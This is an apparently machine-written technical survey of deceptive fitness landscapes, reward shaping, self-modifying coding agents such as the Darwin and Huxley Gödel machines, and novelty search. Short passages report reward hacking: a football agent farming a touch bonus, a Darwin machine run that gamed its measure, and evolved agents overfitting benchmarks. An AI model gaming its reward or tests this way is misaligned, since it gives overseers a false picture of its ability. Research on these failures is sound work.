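The trap works only if the best string's score is not too high. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) lists conditions that are sufficient to make such a function deceptive. For this function, the main condition is that 0000 must score more than the sum of the scores for 1111 and for three ones, minus the score for a single one. That threshold is 4 + 0 − 2 = 2, and 0000 scores 3, so the condition holds. If 1111 scored 5 or more, it would fail.

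Steepest climbing reaches 1111 from only 5 of the 16 strings: 1111 itself and the four strings with three ones. The other 11 lead to 0000. If ten such blocks form a 40-bit string whose score is the sum of the block scores, each block climbs independently, so a random start leads to the best string with probability (5/16)¹⁰, or about 9 in a million. But each block has only 16 settings, so anyone who knew which bits belonged together could find the best string in 160 trials.

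Recombination is more likely to preserve a correct block if its bits sit close together. Suppose the algorithm cuts two 40-bit parents at one of the 39 places between bits and swaps the ends. If a block's four bits are adjacent, 3 of the 39 cuts fall inside it. If each bit is ten places from the next, 30 cuts do. The scores are the same in both arrangements, but recombination is much more likely to break up a 1111 block in the second.

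Recoding the strings can also weaken a trap. Suppose a programmer stores each block with its first three bits flipped whenever the fourth is a one. The best string, 1111, is then stored as 0001, one bit away from 0000. Steepest climbing on the stored strings reaches the best one from 11 of 16 starts, which raises the chance of solving all ten blocks from 9 in a million to 2.4%. Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, showed that a change of representation can turn fully deceptive functions of any length into fully easy ones. Forrest and Mitchell therefore treat deception as a property of a representation, not of the problem. They add that finding a helpful recoding is usually intractable, and the one here required knowing the best string in advance.

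### Correlation between score and distance

Goldberg's definition depends on averages over patterns, which matter mainly to searches that recombine. Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a measure that asks more directly whether the score points towards the goal. If f is a candidate's fitness and d its distance from the global peak, the fitness-distance correlation is

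r = Cov(f, d) / (σ_f · σ_d),

where σ_f and σ_d are the standard deviations of fitness and distance. A strongly negative r means that fitness rises as the search gets closer. By the usual reading, which Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, sets out, a problem is straightforward if r is below −0.15 and misleading if r is above +0.15. Between those values, one has to look at a plot of fitness against distance.

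For the four-bit trap, the correlation r between fitness and distance to the global peak, counted in differing bits, is +0.34, and it is the same for ten joined blocks. Jones and Forrest report that this measure also classes easy deceptive problems as easy and hard non-deceptive ones as hard, which Goldberg's definition can't do. But calculating it requires knowing the global peak, so it can help explain why a search failed on a test problem but can't predict failure on a new one.

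Raising the score for success can also make a problem look easier by both r and Goldberg's definition without helping a climber. If 1111 scores 20 instead of 4, r falls to −0.35, and the problem counts as straightforward. The patterns of one, two and three bits all favour ones as well, as the table's last column shows, so the problem is no longer deceptive by Goldberg's definition. Steepest climbing still succeeds from only 5 of the 16 starts, because a climber compares only neighbours, and the height of a distant peak doesn't affect its moves.

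Altenberg built an example where the correlation between fitness and distance from the best string fails in a different way. Fitness is higher the fewer times a string switches between 0 and 1, with an adjustment that makes the correlation practically zero and leaves no visible structure in the plot. An algorithm using only recombination found the best 24-bit string in all 200 runs, after trying about 0.3% of the space on average. With 50 bits it succeeded in 41% of runs, after about a million trials in a space of a quadrillion strings. The correlation had wrongly implied that the problem was as hard as random search. It predicted the result correctly when Altenberg measured distance in recombination steps instead of differing bits, so a useful distance has to match the moves that the search can make.

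### Defining deception by failure

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective won't reach it in reasonable time. They gave up on predicting difficulty from a problem's structure, arguing that no measure of difficulty is perfect and that in general nobody can know how an algorithm will do without running it. They chose the word "deceptive" because, in their view, the objective function is at fault for misdirecting the search.

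Taken alone, this definition can be criticized as circular. If "deceptive" means that the search fails, then calling a problem deceptive doesn't explain why a search failed on it. The definition is also too broad. Suppose one 20-bit string scores 1 and all the others score 0. No reasonable algorithm will find that string quickly, so the problem counts as deceptive, even though the scores never lead the search away from it.

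But Lehman and Stanley also claim that following the score keeps the population away from the paths that lead to the goal. An experiment can test this causal claim by changing only what the search rewards and keeping the candidates, the variation operator and the budget the same. If the search now reaches the goal, the old score was at least part of the reason for the failure, however one defines deception. Lehman and Stanley made this kind of comparison with robots in mazes and walking robots.

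It still leaves open whether the old score was misleading or just uninformative. Comparing the search with random guessing helps distinguish the two. In the earlier 20-bit trap, only 21 starting strings lead to the best one. A climber that restarts after each failure needs about 11 million evaluations on average, while random guessing needs about one million, so following the score takes about 11 times as many evaluations as ignoring it.

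On the ten-block trap, by contrast, restarted climbing needs about 60 million evaluations, while random guessing needs about a trillion. The score misleads in most places, but each block has four strings from which it leads straight to that block's best string. Following the score is therefore far better than having no guidance, even though a single climb almost always fails.

### Whether deception explains difficulty

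In the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about how much deception contributed to the difficulty of evolutionary search. Mitchell and colleagues objected that nearly all the theory treated it as the leading cause. Their own landscape of eight-bit blocks contained no deception, and they noted that changing its rewards could make it arbitrarily hard. In *Deception Considered Harmful*, Grefenstette (1992) also thought the idea had received too much weight. He criticised averaging a pattern's fitness over all possible strings, because a search uses only the strings in its current population, which selection has already changed. For example, if 0000 and 1111 are the only versions of a trap block left in the population, strings with a first bit of 1 average 4 in that block and the others average 3. Comparing the two averages would have been misleading at the start, but now it favours the correct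 bit.

*The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive* (Das and Whitley, 1991) takes the opposite view. A simple argument supports the claim in its title. If a problem contains no deception, then at every position, comparing strings that have a 0 there with strings that have a 1 favours the bit found in the best string. A search could then find the best string by settling each position separately, which would take 40 comparisons for 40 bits.

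This argument works only if a search can measure the averages. In the problem where one 20-bit string scores 1 and the rest score 0, every comparison favours the right bit. But the difference between the averages is about two in a million, and a search can detect it only if its sample includes the best string. The problem contains no deception by Whitley's definition, yet it's about as hard as a 20-bit problem can be.

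Forrest and Mitchell examined a less extreme case, a set of functions that Reiko Tanese had designed to range from easy to hard. Each function has 32 terms, and each term depends on a chosen set of bits, eight in the version they studied. A term adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on whether an even or odd number of those bits are ones. With 32-bit strings, an evolutionary algorithm never found the optimum in 20 runs, and its best strings averaged 88.1% of the maximum. Repeated hill climbing never found it either, but its best strings averaged 95.4%.

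The evolutionary algorithm struggled because the terms had to share bits, so satisfying one often spoiled another. When Forrest and Mitchell spread the same number of terms over 128 bits, the algorithm found the optimum in 19 of 20 runs, even though the space was vastly larger. Patterns with fewer than eight fixed bits also gave no information, so recombination had no useful smaller patterns to combine. Misleading patterns weren't the main reason. Forrest and Mitchell proved that these functions can't be fully deceptive, because every set of competing patterns has a winner that contains the optimum.

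The critics have the stronger argument about what makes a problem hard. Whitley's "some deception" is a weak condition that many problems meet, and it need not make them hard. Forrest and Mitchell note that some supposedly deceptive problems have a second-best peak almost as high as the best, so it hardly matters which one a search finds. On the ten-block trap, the average climb ends with a score of about 33 out of 40, which is perhaps good enough for an engineer unless they need the best string.

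### Sparse and deceptive rewards

In reinforcement learning, a dense reward gives feedback on every step, such as a point for each metre closer to a target. A sparse reward gives useful feedback only at the goal. A deceptive reward gives feedback before the goal is reached, but the behaviour that earns it leads away from the best result.

Sparse rewards can fail when success requires a long chain of correct moves. An agent that must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row will succeed by chance about once in a million attempts. On shorter tasks, sparse rewards may only slow learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With the sparse reward, the agent lost 1 point for each step and earned 100 for reaching the target. Over five training runs, it learned more slowly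 than with a dense reward but performed equally well by the end.

The penalty in that test was the same whatever the agent did, so standing still did not reduce it. If the penalty applies only to actions, standing still avoids it. Suppose that random actions incur a penalty of 2 points per attempt and reach a goal worth 100 points once in a thousand attempts. Exploring then loses 1.9 points per attempt on average, while doing nothing loses none. An agent that improves its average reward will learn to stay still, although it could earn 98 points per attempt if it knew the way to the goal.

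*Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) measured this effect by comparing dense rewards, sparse rewards, and sparse rewards with a penalty for every action, while keeping the algorithms' settings the same. One task was to swing a pendulum upright. With the sparse reward, soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, did well and slightly outperformed a version with an added exploration method called SEE, which seeks out situations where the agent's predictions of future reward are wrong. When actions were penalized, no run of the ordinary algorithm reached the goal. The version with SEE remained reliable under all three kinds of reward. The pendulum and the goal were the same each time, so the action penalty accounts for the failure, and SEE's results show that a different way of exploring was enough to overcome it.

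A small reward close to the start can have the same effect as a penalty. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a grid with a nearby goal worth 0.25 and a distant goal worth 1. Their training method slowly increases the size of rewards, which gives recent experience more weight, and they say this may do harm when rewards are deceptive. Once an agent begins to collect the small reward, its recent experience contains little else.

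Whether such a grid is deceptive also depends on how much the agent values future rewards. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the distant goal is worth more if it is at most 137 steps further away than the near one. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 13 steps. Beyond that limit, the agent maximizes the stated objective by stopping at the near goal.

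### Bonuses that create traps

Reward shaping addresses a sparse reward by adding a bonus for progress, such as the factory planner's credit for early steps. But an agent can easily learn to collect the bonus rather than pursue the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

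The harm depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose a goal is worth 10 and ends the game, the agent can touch the ball every second step, and γ = 0.99. With a bonus of 0.1 per touch, endless touching is worth about 5. Scoring is still better if the agent can do it within about 68 steps, but an untrained agent will discover touching long before it scores, so the bonus is deceptive. With a bonus of 1, endless touching is worth about 50, so scoring is no longer the best policy (rule for choosing actions) and the objective is misspecified.

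Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add a bonus without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how good it is to be there. A step from s to s′ then earns the additional reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward for moving to a better state and loses it again when it leaves. If touching the ball has potential 1 and standing away from it has potential 0, the first touch gives a reward of 0.99. Moving away on the next step gives a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so touching the ball and leaving adds no reward overall.

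The same cancellation happens along any path. Over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted sum of all the bonuses is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount is set by the starting state, so every policy's total changes equally and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds even if the potential is completely wrong or changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes.

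The condition on final states is easy to violate. If a dead end that finishes the episode has potential 5 and the goal gives a reward of 1, an agent can get more reward by running into the dead end than by reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the condition also applies when a time limit ends an episode early.

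### A guarantee about the best policy, not about finding it

For many learners, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing their initial estimates of future reward. These learners store an estimate, called a value, for each action in each state, and usually pick the action with the highest value. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) states that, given the same sequence of experience, learning with shaping produces the same policies as learning without shaping from initial values equal to the potential. A good potential therefore helps by giving the learner better initial values, and how much it helps depends on the values the learner would otherwise have started with.

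Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent had to go from one corner to the opposite one. They used the ideal potential, which is the true value of each state under the best policy. This potential gives every best action a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action a negative one, so the agent only has to recognise the zeros. The agent quickly learned to do so when its initial value estimates were 0.01. It also learned fast when they were zero, but took longer to become reliable. When they were 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

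A learner judges each reward against its current estimate. If all values start at 1, even the best action returns less than estimated, and the agent keeps switching to actions it hasn't tried. If they start at −1, a poor action can look better than all the untried ones, and the agent repeats whatever it did first. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state. They warn that this can make ending the episode look too attractive or too unattractive, which limits the correction's use when episodes are short or when it matters where they end.

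Individual bonuses can also have the wrong sign. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 50 to 50.4 gives a bonus of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1, so the agent receives a penalty for getting closer to the goal. Later bonuses offset this penalty, but an agent at the start of training hasn't seen them yet.

Potential-based shaping makes no difference to a search that scores only whole episodes. Suppose an engineer evolves robot controllers, starts every trial from the same position and uses the total discounted reward as fitness. Shaping subtracts the same constant, Φ(s₀), from every controller's fitness, so tournament selection picks the same winners and every local peak and valley stays where it was. To get the search off a local peak, the engineer has to change how fitness ranks the controllers.

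## When a candidate's score does not predict its descendants

The objective function scores only what a candidate does now. A search could instead rank candidates by what they could lead to. On the ten-position landscape, position 3 is higher than position 6, but position 6 leads to the global peak and position 3 doesn't lead to anything higher. Biologists use the term "evolvability" for the capacity to evolve. In a search, a candidate is evolvable if changes to it and its descendants tend to produce better candidates.

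Evolvability is hard to measure because most searches discard weak candidates before anyone can see what their descendants would achieve. Coding agents that rewrite their own code are an exception, because researchers keep the whole family tree with its test results and can compare an agent's score with its descendants' scores. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that supplies the model's instructions and tools. In the systems described here, the model's weights stay fixed, and an agent produces a child by editing a copy of its scaffold.

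### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove that about a typical change to a coding agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Each round has five steps:

1. The program draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
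2. A second language model reads the parent's test logs and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts ten coding tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
5. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, however low its score.

An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children becomes a parent with probability proportional to

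w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n).

An agent that scores 50% and has four children has a weight of 0.10, while an agent that scores 30% and has none has a weight of 0.12. A higher score therefore raises an agent's weight, but a weaker agent can outweigh a strong one that has already had several children.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran three reduced versions.

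| Version | Parent of each new agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Any archived agent, by the formula | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | By the formula, but the starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No open-ended exploration | Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

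The last row is a poor test of objective-driven search, though its result is the most striking. That version builds on its latest agent even when the latest edit made it worse, so the damage from one bad edit carries over to every later agent. The greedy version is the fairer comparison, and it scores about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is probably not due to chance, unless the greedy version's scores vary much more.

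Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. The greedy version, which always starts from the best scorer, would have passed over both, even though their line led to an agent better than all its predecessors. However, scores on small sets of tasks are noisy. For an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks on average, chance alone can produce a standard error of up to about six points, so a small drop may be a measurement error rather than a real decline.

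### Scoring a whole line of descent

The Darwin machine gives weak agents a chance without judging which of them deserve it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which appeared in October 2025, tries to make that judgement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, borrow the biologist Julian Huxley's term clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the score one can expect from the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

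CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in C(a) ].

C(a) is the clade of agent a at the end of the search, and U(a′) is the share of benchmark tasks that agent a′ solves. The expectation also depends on the search method, since even a promising agent has no descendants if the search never modifies it.

Nobody can observe this value during a search, so the program estimates it by pooling every test that the clade has taken so far:

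estimated CMP = passed tests in the clade / all tests in the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 24 and 21. Its estimate is 75/180, or 42%. Agent B passes 24, but its children pass 30 and 33, so its estimate is 87/180, or 48%. The search would tend to modify B, although A has the higher score. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the agent's estimate, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. Clades with few tests have wide distributions, so their agents are sometimes chosen despite lower estimates. A separate rule selects which agent to test next, one task at a time, and favours agents that are doing well, so the clade's best members count for more in the pooled rate.

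To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants in finished family trees. They then correlated these scores with the measure that guides each method. The comparison included SICA, an earlier system that always modifies its best-scoring agent. The table gives correlations weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction, with unweighted correlations in brackets.

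| Guide | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score (Darwin) | 0.285 (0.406) | 0.383 (0.357) |
| Agent's own score (SICA) | 0.444 (0.444) | 0.274 (0.274) |
| Clade's pooled rate (Huxley) | 0.778 (0.512) | 0.626 (0.873) |

An agent's own score therefore predicts its descendants' performance only weakly. A correlation of 0.444 accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The clade's rate is a better predictor in every column, though only slightly in the unweighted SWE-bench figures. Wang and colleagues avoided circularity by leaving out the agent's own tests and the branch that held its best descendant. Still, pooling many tests reduces noise, so a clade's rate may simply be a cleaner measure of how good its members already are. The correlation also partly reflects which branches the search expanded most, because an agent with twenty descendants has more chances of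 a high maximum score than an agent with two.

In other records too, top scorers were not always the best parents. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes agents that design training algorithms, with three parents kept in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the strongest eventual descendant did not come from the top scorer. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents, the lower scorer had the stronger descendant, which is about what chance would produce. But all these parents had already survived selection, so their scores probably differed little. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues had four pools of four agents each produce children by the same process. The highest scorer's children did not improve most on their parent in any pool. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a high scorer's children have less room to improve on their parent and can still be the best.

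### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to exact clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that

- only the final agent's score matters;
- an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before;
- searching for proofs uses none of the budget;
- each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget.

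The machine in the proof also has an exact description of how its score is calculated. At each step it must continue from either a parent or its child, and it can never return to the other. An agent's value is therefore what its own lineage will eventually achieve, which is its clade metaproductivity, and choosing the agent with the higher value is optimal.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a search that uses the estimate, because the estimate is an average over the clade so far, while the definition concerns the best agent the clade will ever produce. A clade with one excellent agent and many failures can have a low average and still be the right one to pursue.

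The Huxley machine did a little better than its rivals and took much less computing. With 800 test attempts and a starting score of 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, it reached 56.7%, two tasks more than the Darwin machine's 53.3%, while SICA reached 50.0%. The Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours against the Darwin machine's 1,231, but much of that saving comes from running tests and edits in parallel and dropping poor agents early, so it is not evidence that the search chose better parents.

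Crediting parents with their children's success can make a search worse. *Organon* (2026) reports a search for fast programs that ranked each candidate by the higher of its own result and its best child's. A parent with a speed-up of 1.13 stayed ahead of a candidate with 2.85, and the search produced the two worst results of its batch. The child already contained the good edit, so the search would probably have gained more by working on the child.

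### Better parents or better edits?

The Mendel Gödel Machine lets us separate the two, at least roughly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents and changed the information the agent gets when it edits itself. Earlier systems base each edit on one failed task. The Mendel machine can also show the agent its attempts at two different tasks, which helps distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or show it how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. To make these comparisons available, it more often selects tasks that some agent has already failed.

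Both machines started from the same agent, which solved 50.8% of a subset of about 60 Polyglot tasks, and both had 200 test attempts and 24 new agents. The Huxley machine reached 77.9% and the Mendel machine 93.2%. On SWE-bench, both started at 68.3%, and the Huxley machine reached 73.3% and the Mendel machine 78.3%. Both chose parents by the same rule, so better-informed edits are the most likely cause of the Mendel machine's higher scores.

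The ablations complicate this explanation. The Mendel machine scored 79.7% without the comparison across tasks and 74.6% without the comparison across lineages, the latter two tasks below the Huxley machine's score. Either the two comparisons help only in combination or the results vary a great deal between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limited them to few independent runs.

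*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) gives further evidence that edits matter. Its method predicts what an edit will do before the agent makes it. In the typical run, new agents' average success rate on preliminary tasks rose from 17.0% to 29.5%.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) compared both approaches on two benchmarks with two models, running each of the four settings twelve times. They gave every method the same number of test attempts and scored the final agents on tasks not used in the search. Huxley selection beat choosing parents by their own scores in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But it also tested 144 or 176 children, against 24 for the other method, which had spent most of its attempts on a preliminary sample of edits. Huxley selection's advantage may therefore come from testing more children.

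A third method, which also tested 24 children after the same preliminary sample, gives a cleaner comparison. It scored eight proposed edits before running any of them, using the parent's score and a numerical summary of each edit's text. It scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher than a method that used the parent's score alone. Clade statistics can't choose among untested edits because, as Darzi and colleagues point out, a new agent has no test results and no descendants, so its draw averages 0.5 whatever its code contains.

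The evidence for better edits is therefore stronger than the evidence for better judgements of potential. No experiment here changes only the rule for choosing parents while keeping the edits, the number of children and the testing schedule fixed over many runs. The greedy version of the Darwin machine comes closest. Its result supports giving weaker agents a chance, but doing that is easier than knowing which weaker agents to pick.

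### What it costs to judge potential

Judging an agent by its descendants requires creating and testing them first. In the Polyglot experiments in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), a new agent cost about $0.12 to make and $6.00 to test on 50 tasks. The Huxley machine saves money by testing sparingly. Its settings allow about 55 agents per 800 test attempts, an average of about 15 each, which is too few to judge any single agent reliably.

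Fu and colleagues use a language model as a judge that reads the code of two agents and picks the more promising one. Each comparison costs about $0.04, and each new agent gets at most ten. In one run, the judge ranked agent 17 first although others had higher test scores, and its child, agent 25, became the best of the run at 42%. The judge's rankings can also correct a misleading score. On a set of terminal tasks, the agent with the highest score during the search solved 28.1% of the full benchmark, slightly less than the starting agent. The agent the judge ranked first had solved one fewer task during the search but solved 36.7% of the full benchmark. The top scorer's main addition was a checking step that was switched off by default, which a test score would not reveal.

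*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that searches without test scores. ELITE makes seven different children of one parent, has a language model read their code, and combines the compatible improvements into a single new agent. It checks only that the result runs properly. The table gives averages over three runs with the same model. The methods that use test scores to guide their search get them from 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

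| | Start | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test attempts during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Cost of the search | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

ELITE nearly matches the Darwin and Huxley agents on the tasks that guided their search, without estimating any agent's potential. It does clearly better on the other benchmarks, where those two barely differ from the agent they started with.

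### A longer view of the same objective

That last comparison points to a limit that clade metaproductivity does not remove. The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines may accept a lower score now, but only to reach a higher score on the same benchmark later. When Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to keep whichever of the seven children scored best on a sample of the Pro tasks, its Pro score rose to 91.7%, while its scores on the other two benchmarks fell to 70.0% and 62.0%. This was a single run, but the result is what one would expect if selection rewards habits that suit the test.

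Gains on one benchmark sometimes carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues' best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, and Liu and colleagues' Polyglot agent improved on two other benchmarks by 10 and 13 points. But *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied evolved scaffolds and found that overfitting or extra computation at the time of use explained a large share of the gain in many settings. One run of the Darwin machine gamed its measure. A higher total score can also hide losses on individual tasks. Each of the sixteen evolved agents in *Beneath the Surface* failed all eight attempts at some tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once.

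Even an exact value of clade metaproductivity would measure only how well an agent's descendants perform on the benchmark. If the descendants would develop a useful skill that no task tests, that skill would not raise the agent's value or make the search more likely to modify the agent.

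## Searching for novelty instead of the objective

Every search described so far ranks candidates by progress towards an objective, even if it measures that progress in a candidate's descendants. Novelty search instead ranks candidates by how differently they behave from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), explained the idea with a robot in a maze. The first robots run into a wall and stop. A robot that runs into a different wall earns a reward, even if that wall is no closer to the exit. Once the search has found a few ways to hit walls, a robot has to avoid them to do something new, so the search should eventually produce one that gets through the maze.

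Lehman and Stanley reasoned that an objective function often fails to reward stepping stones, and that nobody knows in advance which candidates those are. Rewarding everything new preserves the stepping stones, along with many useless candidates. This is practical only if there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. For example, a neural network that controls a robot in a closed maze has endless possible settings, but the robot can stop in only a limited number of places.

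### How the search works

The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers or labels that records what a candidate does. For a maze robot, it could be the two coordinates of the point where it stops. Two robots that stop in the same place then count as identical, even if their routes or networks differ.

A candidate's novelty is the average distance from its descriptor to the k nearest others:

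ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest descriptors in the current population and the archive, a store of earlier candidates. Suppose five robots in a straight corridor stop at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 metres, and k = 2. The robot at 9 metres is 6 and 7 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 6.5. Each robot at 2 metres has a novelty of 0.5. If the exit is at 0 metres, an objective-driven search ranks the robot at 9 metres last, but novelty search ranks it first.

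Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Run the new candidates and record their descriptors.
2. Calculate the novelty of each.
3. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Choose the most novel candidates as parents and vary them.
5. Stop if a candidate has reached the goal.

The goal is used only in the last step and does not affect which candidates reproduce. Novelty is also temporary. If two more robots stop at 9 metres, the first robot to stop there has zero novelty, so no candidate can remain a peak for long.

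On a jump function with 20 bits and a valley of width 3, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs about 19,000 trials to leap from 17 ones to 20. Novelty search can cross the valley one bit at a time if its descriptor is the number of ones, because it keeps strings with 18 and 19 ones for being new, despite their very low fitness. If it always varied the string with the most ones, it would need fewer than 100 trials on average. A real novelty search would need more, because it would also explore strings with few ones. If the descriptor were the whole string, there would be over a million behaviours, and nothing would draw the search towards 20 ones.

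### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on neural networks evolved with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen had introduced in 2002. NEAT evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights. It starts with simple networks, and occasional mutations add a connection or a node. Each addition gets a permanent number, which lets recombination line up the matching parts of two networks. NEAT also groups similar networks into species whose members share fitness, so a new structure has time to improve before it competes with the whole population.

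In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of NEAT that differed only in what they rewarded. Each version evolved networks to steer a robot through two mazes, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. The objective-driven version rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal. Novelty search used the stopping place as its descriptor, with k = 15 and a population of 250. The third version gave each robot a random fitness. Both mazes have dead ends close to the goal, and in the hard one a robot must first pass through areas that score much worse on the objective.

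| | Novelty | Objective | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average evaluations to solve | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Walking robot, average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | – |
| Walking robot, best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | – |

On the hard maze, following the objective worked about as well as choosing parents at random, so the experiment shows that the score didn't help there, but not that it did harm. The score did help on the medium maze, where the objective-driven version succeeded in every run and the random version in only about half. Novelty search was still three times as fast as the objective-driven version.

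Walking is a harder test, because a robot can't get far without balance and rhythm. The simulated robot had two legs, six controllable joint movements and no torso, and its network's only inputs were whether each foot touched the ground. Objective-driven search rewarded the distance covered in 15 seconds. The descriptor for novelty search recorded the robot's position once a second. Nearly all early robots fall over, and one that starts to swing its legs in a useful rhythm may fall sooner than one that lunges forward. More than 40% of the objective-driven runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. Over 50 runs of each method, the difference in average distance was about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the descriptor included information about the timing of each movement that the objective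 function did not use.

Novelty search also found smaller networks. Its solutions to the medium maze had 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for objective-driven search, and its best walkers had 88 connections, compared with 273. Part of the difference in the maze may be because the objective-driven runs took longer to succeed, and NEAT keeps adding connections during a run.

All three versions used NEAT, which protects variety among networks by grouping them into species. Protecting variety is the usual remedy for premature convergence, but it wasn't enough for the objective-driven version, perhaps because networks with different wiring can still drive into the same dead end.

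### What the maze result depends on

Lehman and Stanley then repeated the hard maze with one change at a time.

| Change to novelty search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 39 of 40 runs solved, in 35,109 evaluations on average |
| Archive limited to the latest 250 entries | 40 of 40 solved, in 38,324 |
| Descriptor records 200 positions along the route (400 numbers) | No significant loss of speed |
| Descriptor records only the square of a 4 × 4 grid where the robot stops | 117,107 evaluations on average |
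| Descriptor is the fitness score, based on distance to the goal | 11 of 40 solved |
| Two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 solved |

The coarse grid, which distinguished only 16 behaviours, was the slowest of the 24 grids that the researchers tried, which ranged from 2 × 2 squares to about 17 million squares on each side. Novelty search still solved the maze about as reliably as before. Only four of the 960 runs across all the grids failed to find a solution within 500,000 evaluations and had to start again. The search can work without a robot's exact stopping point, as long as it distinguishes places that are far apart.

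Using the fitness score as the descriptor breaks that condition. Two robots on opposite sides of the goal count as the same if they are equally far from it, so a robot in a dead end can keep the search from recognizing a stepping stone elsewhere as new. This test is also the fairest comparison in the paper, because both searches receive the same single number. Rewarding unusual scores solves the maze in 11 runs, compared with 3 (4 according to a later passage) for rewarding high scores. Ignoring whether a score is high or low therefore helps by itself. But novelty search solved 39 runs when the descriptor was both coordinates of the robot's stopping place, so much of its success on this maze came from that extra information.

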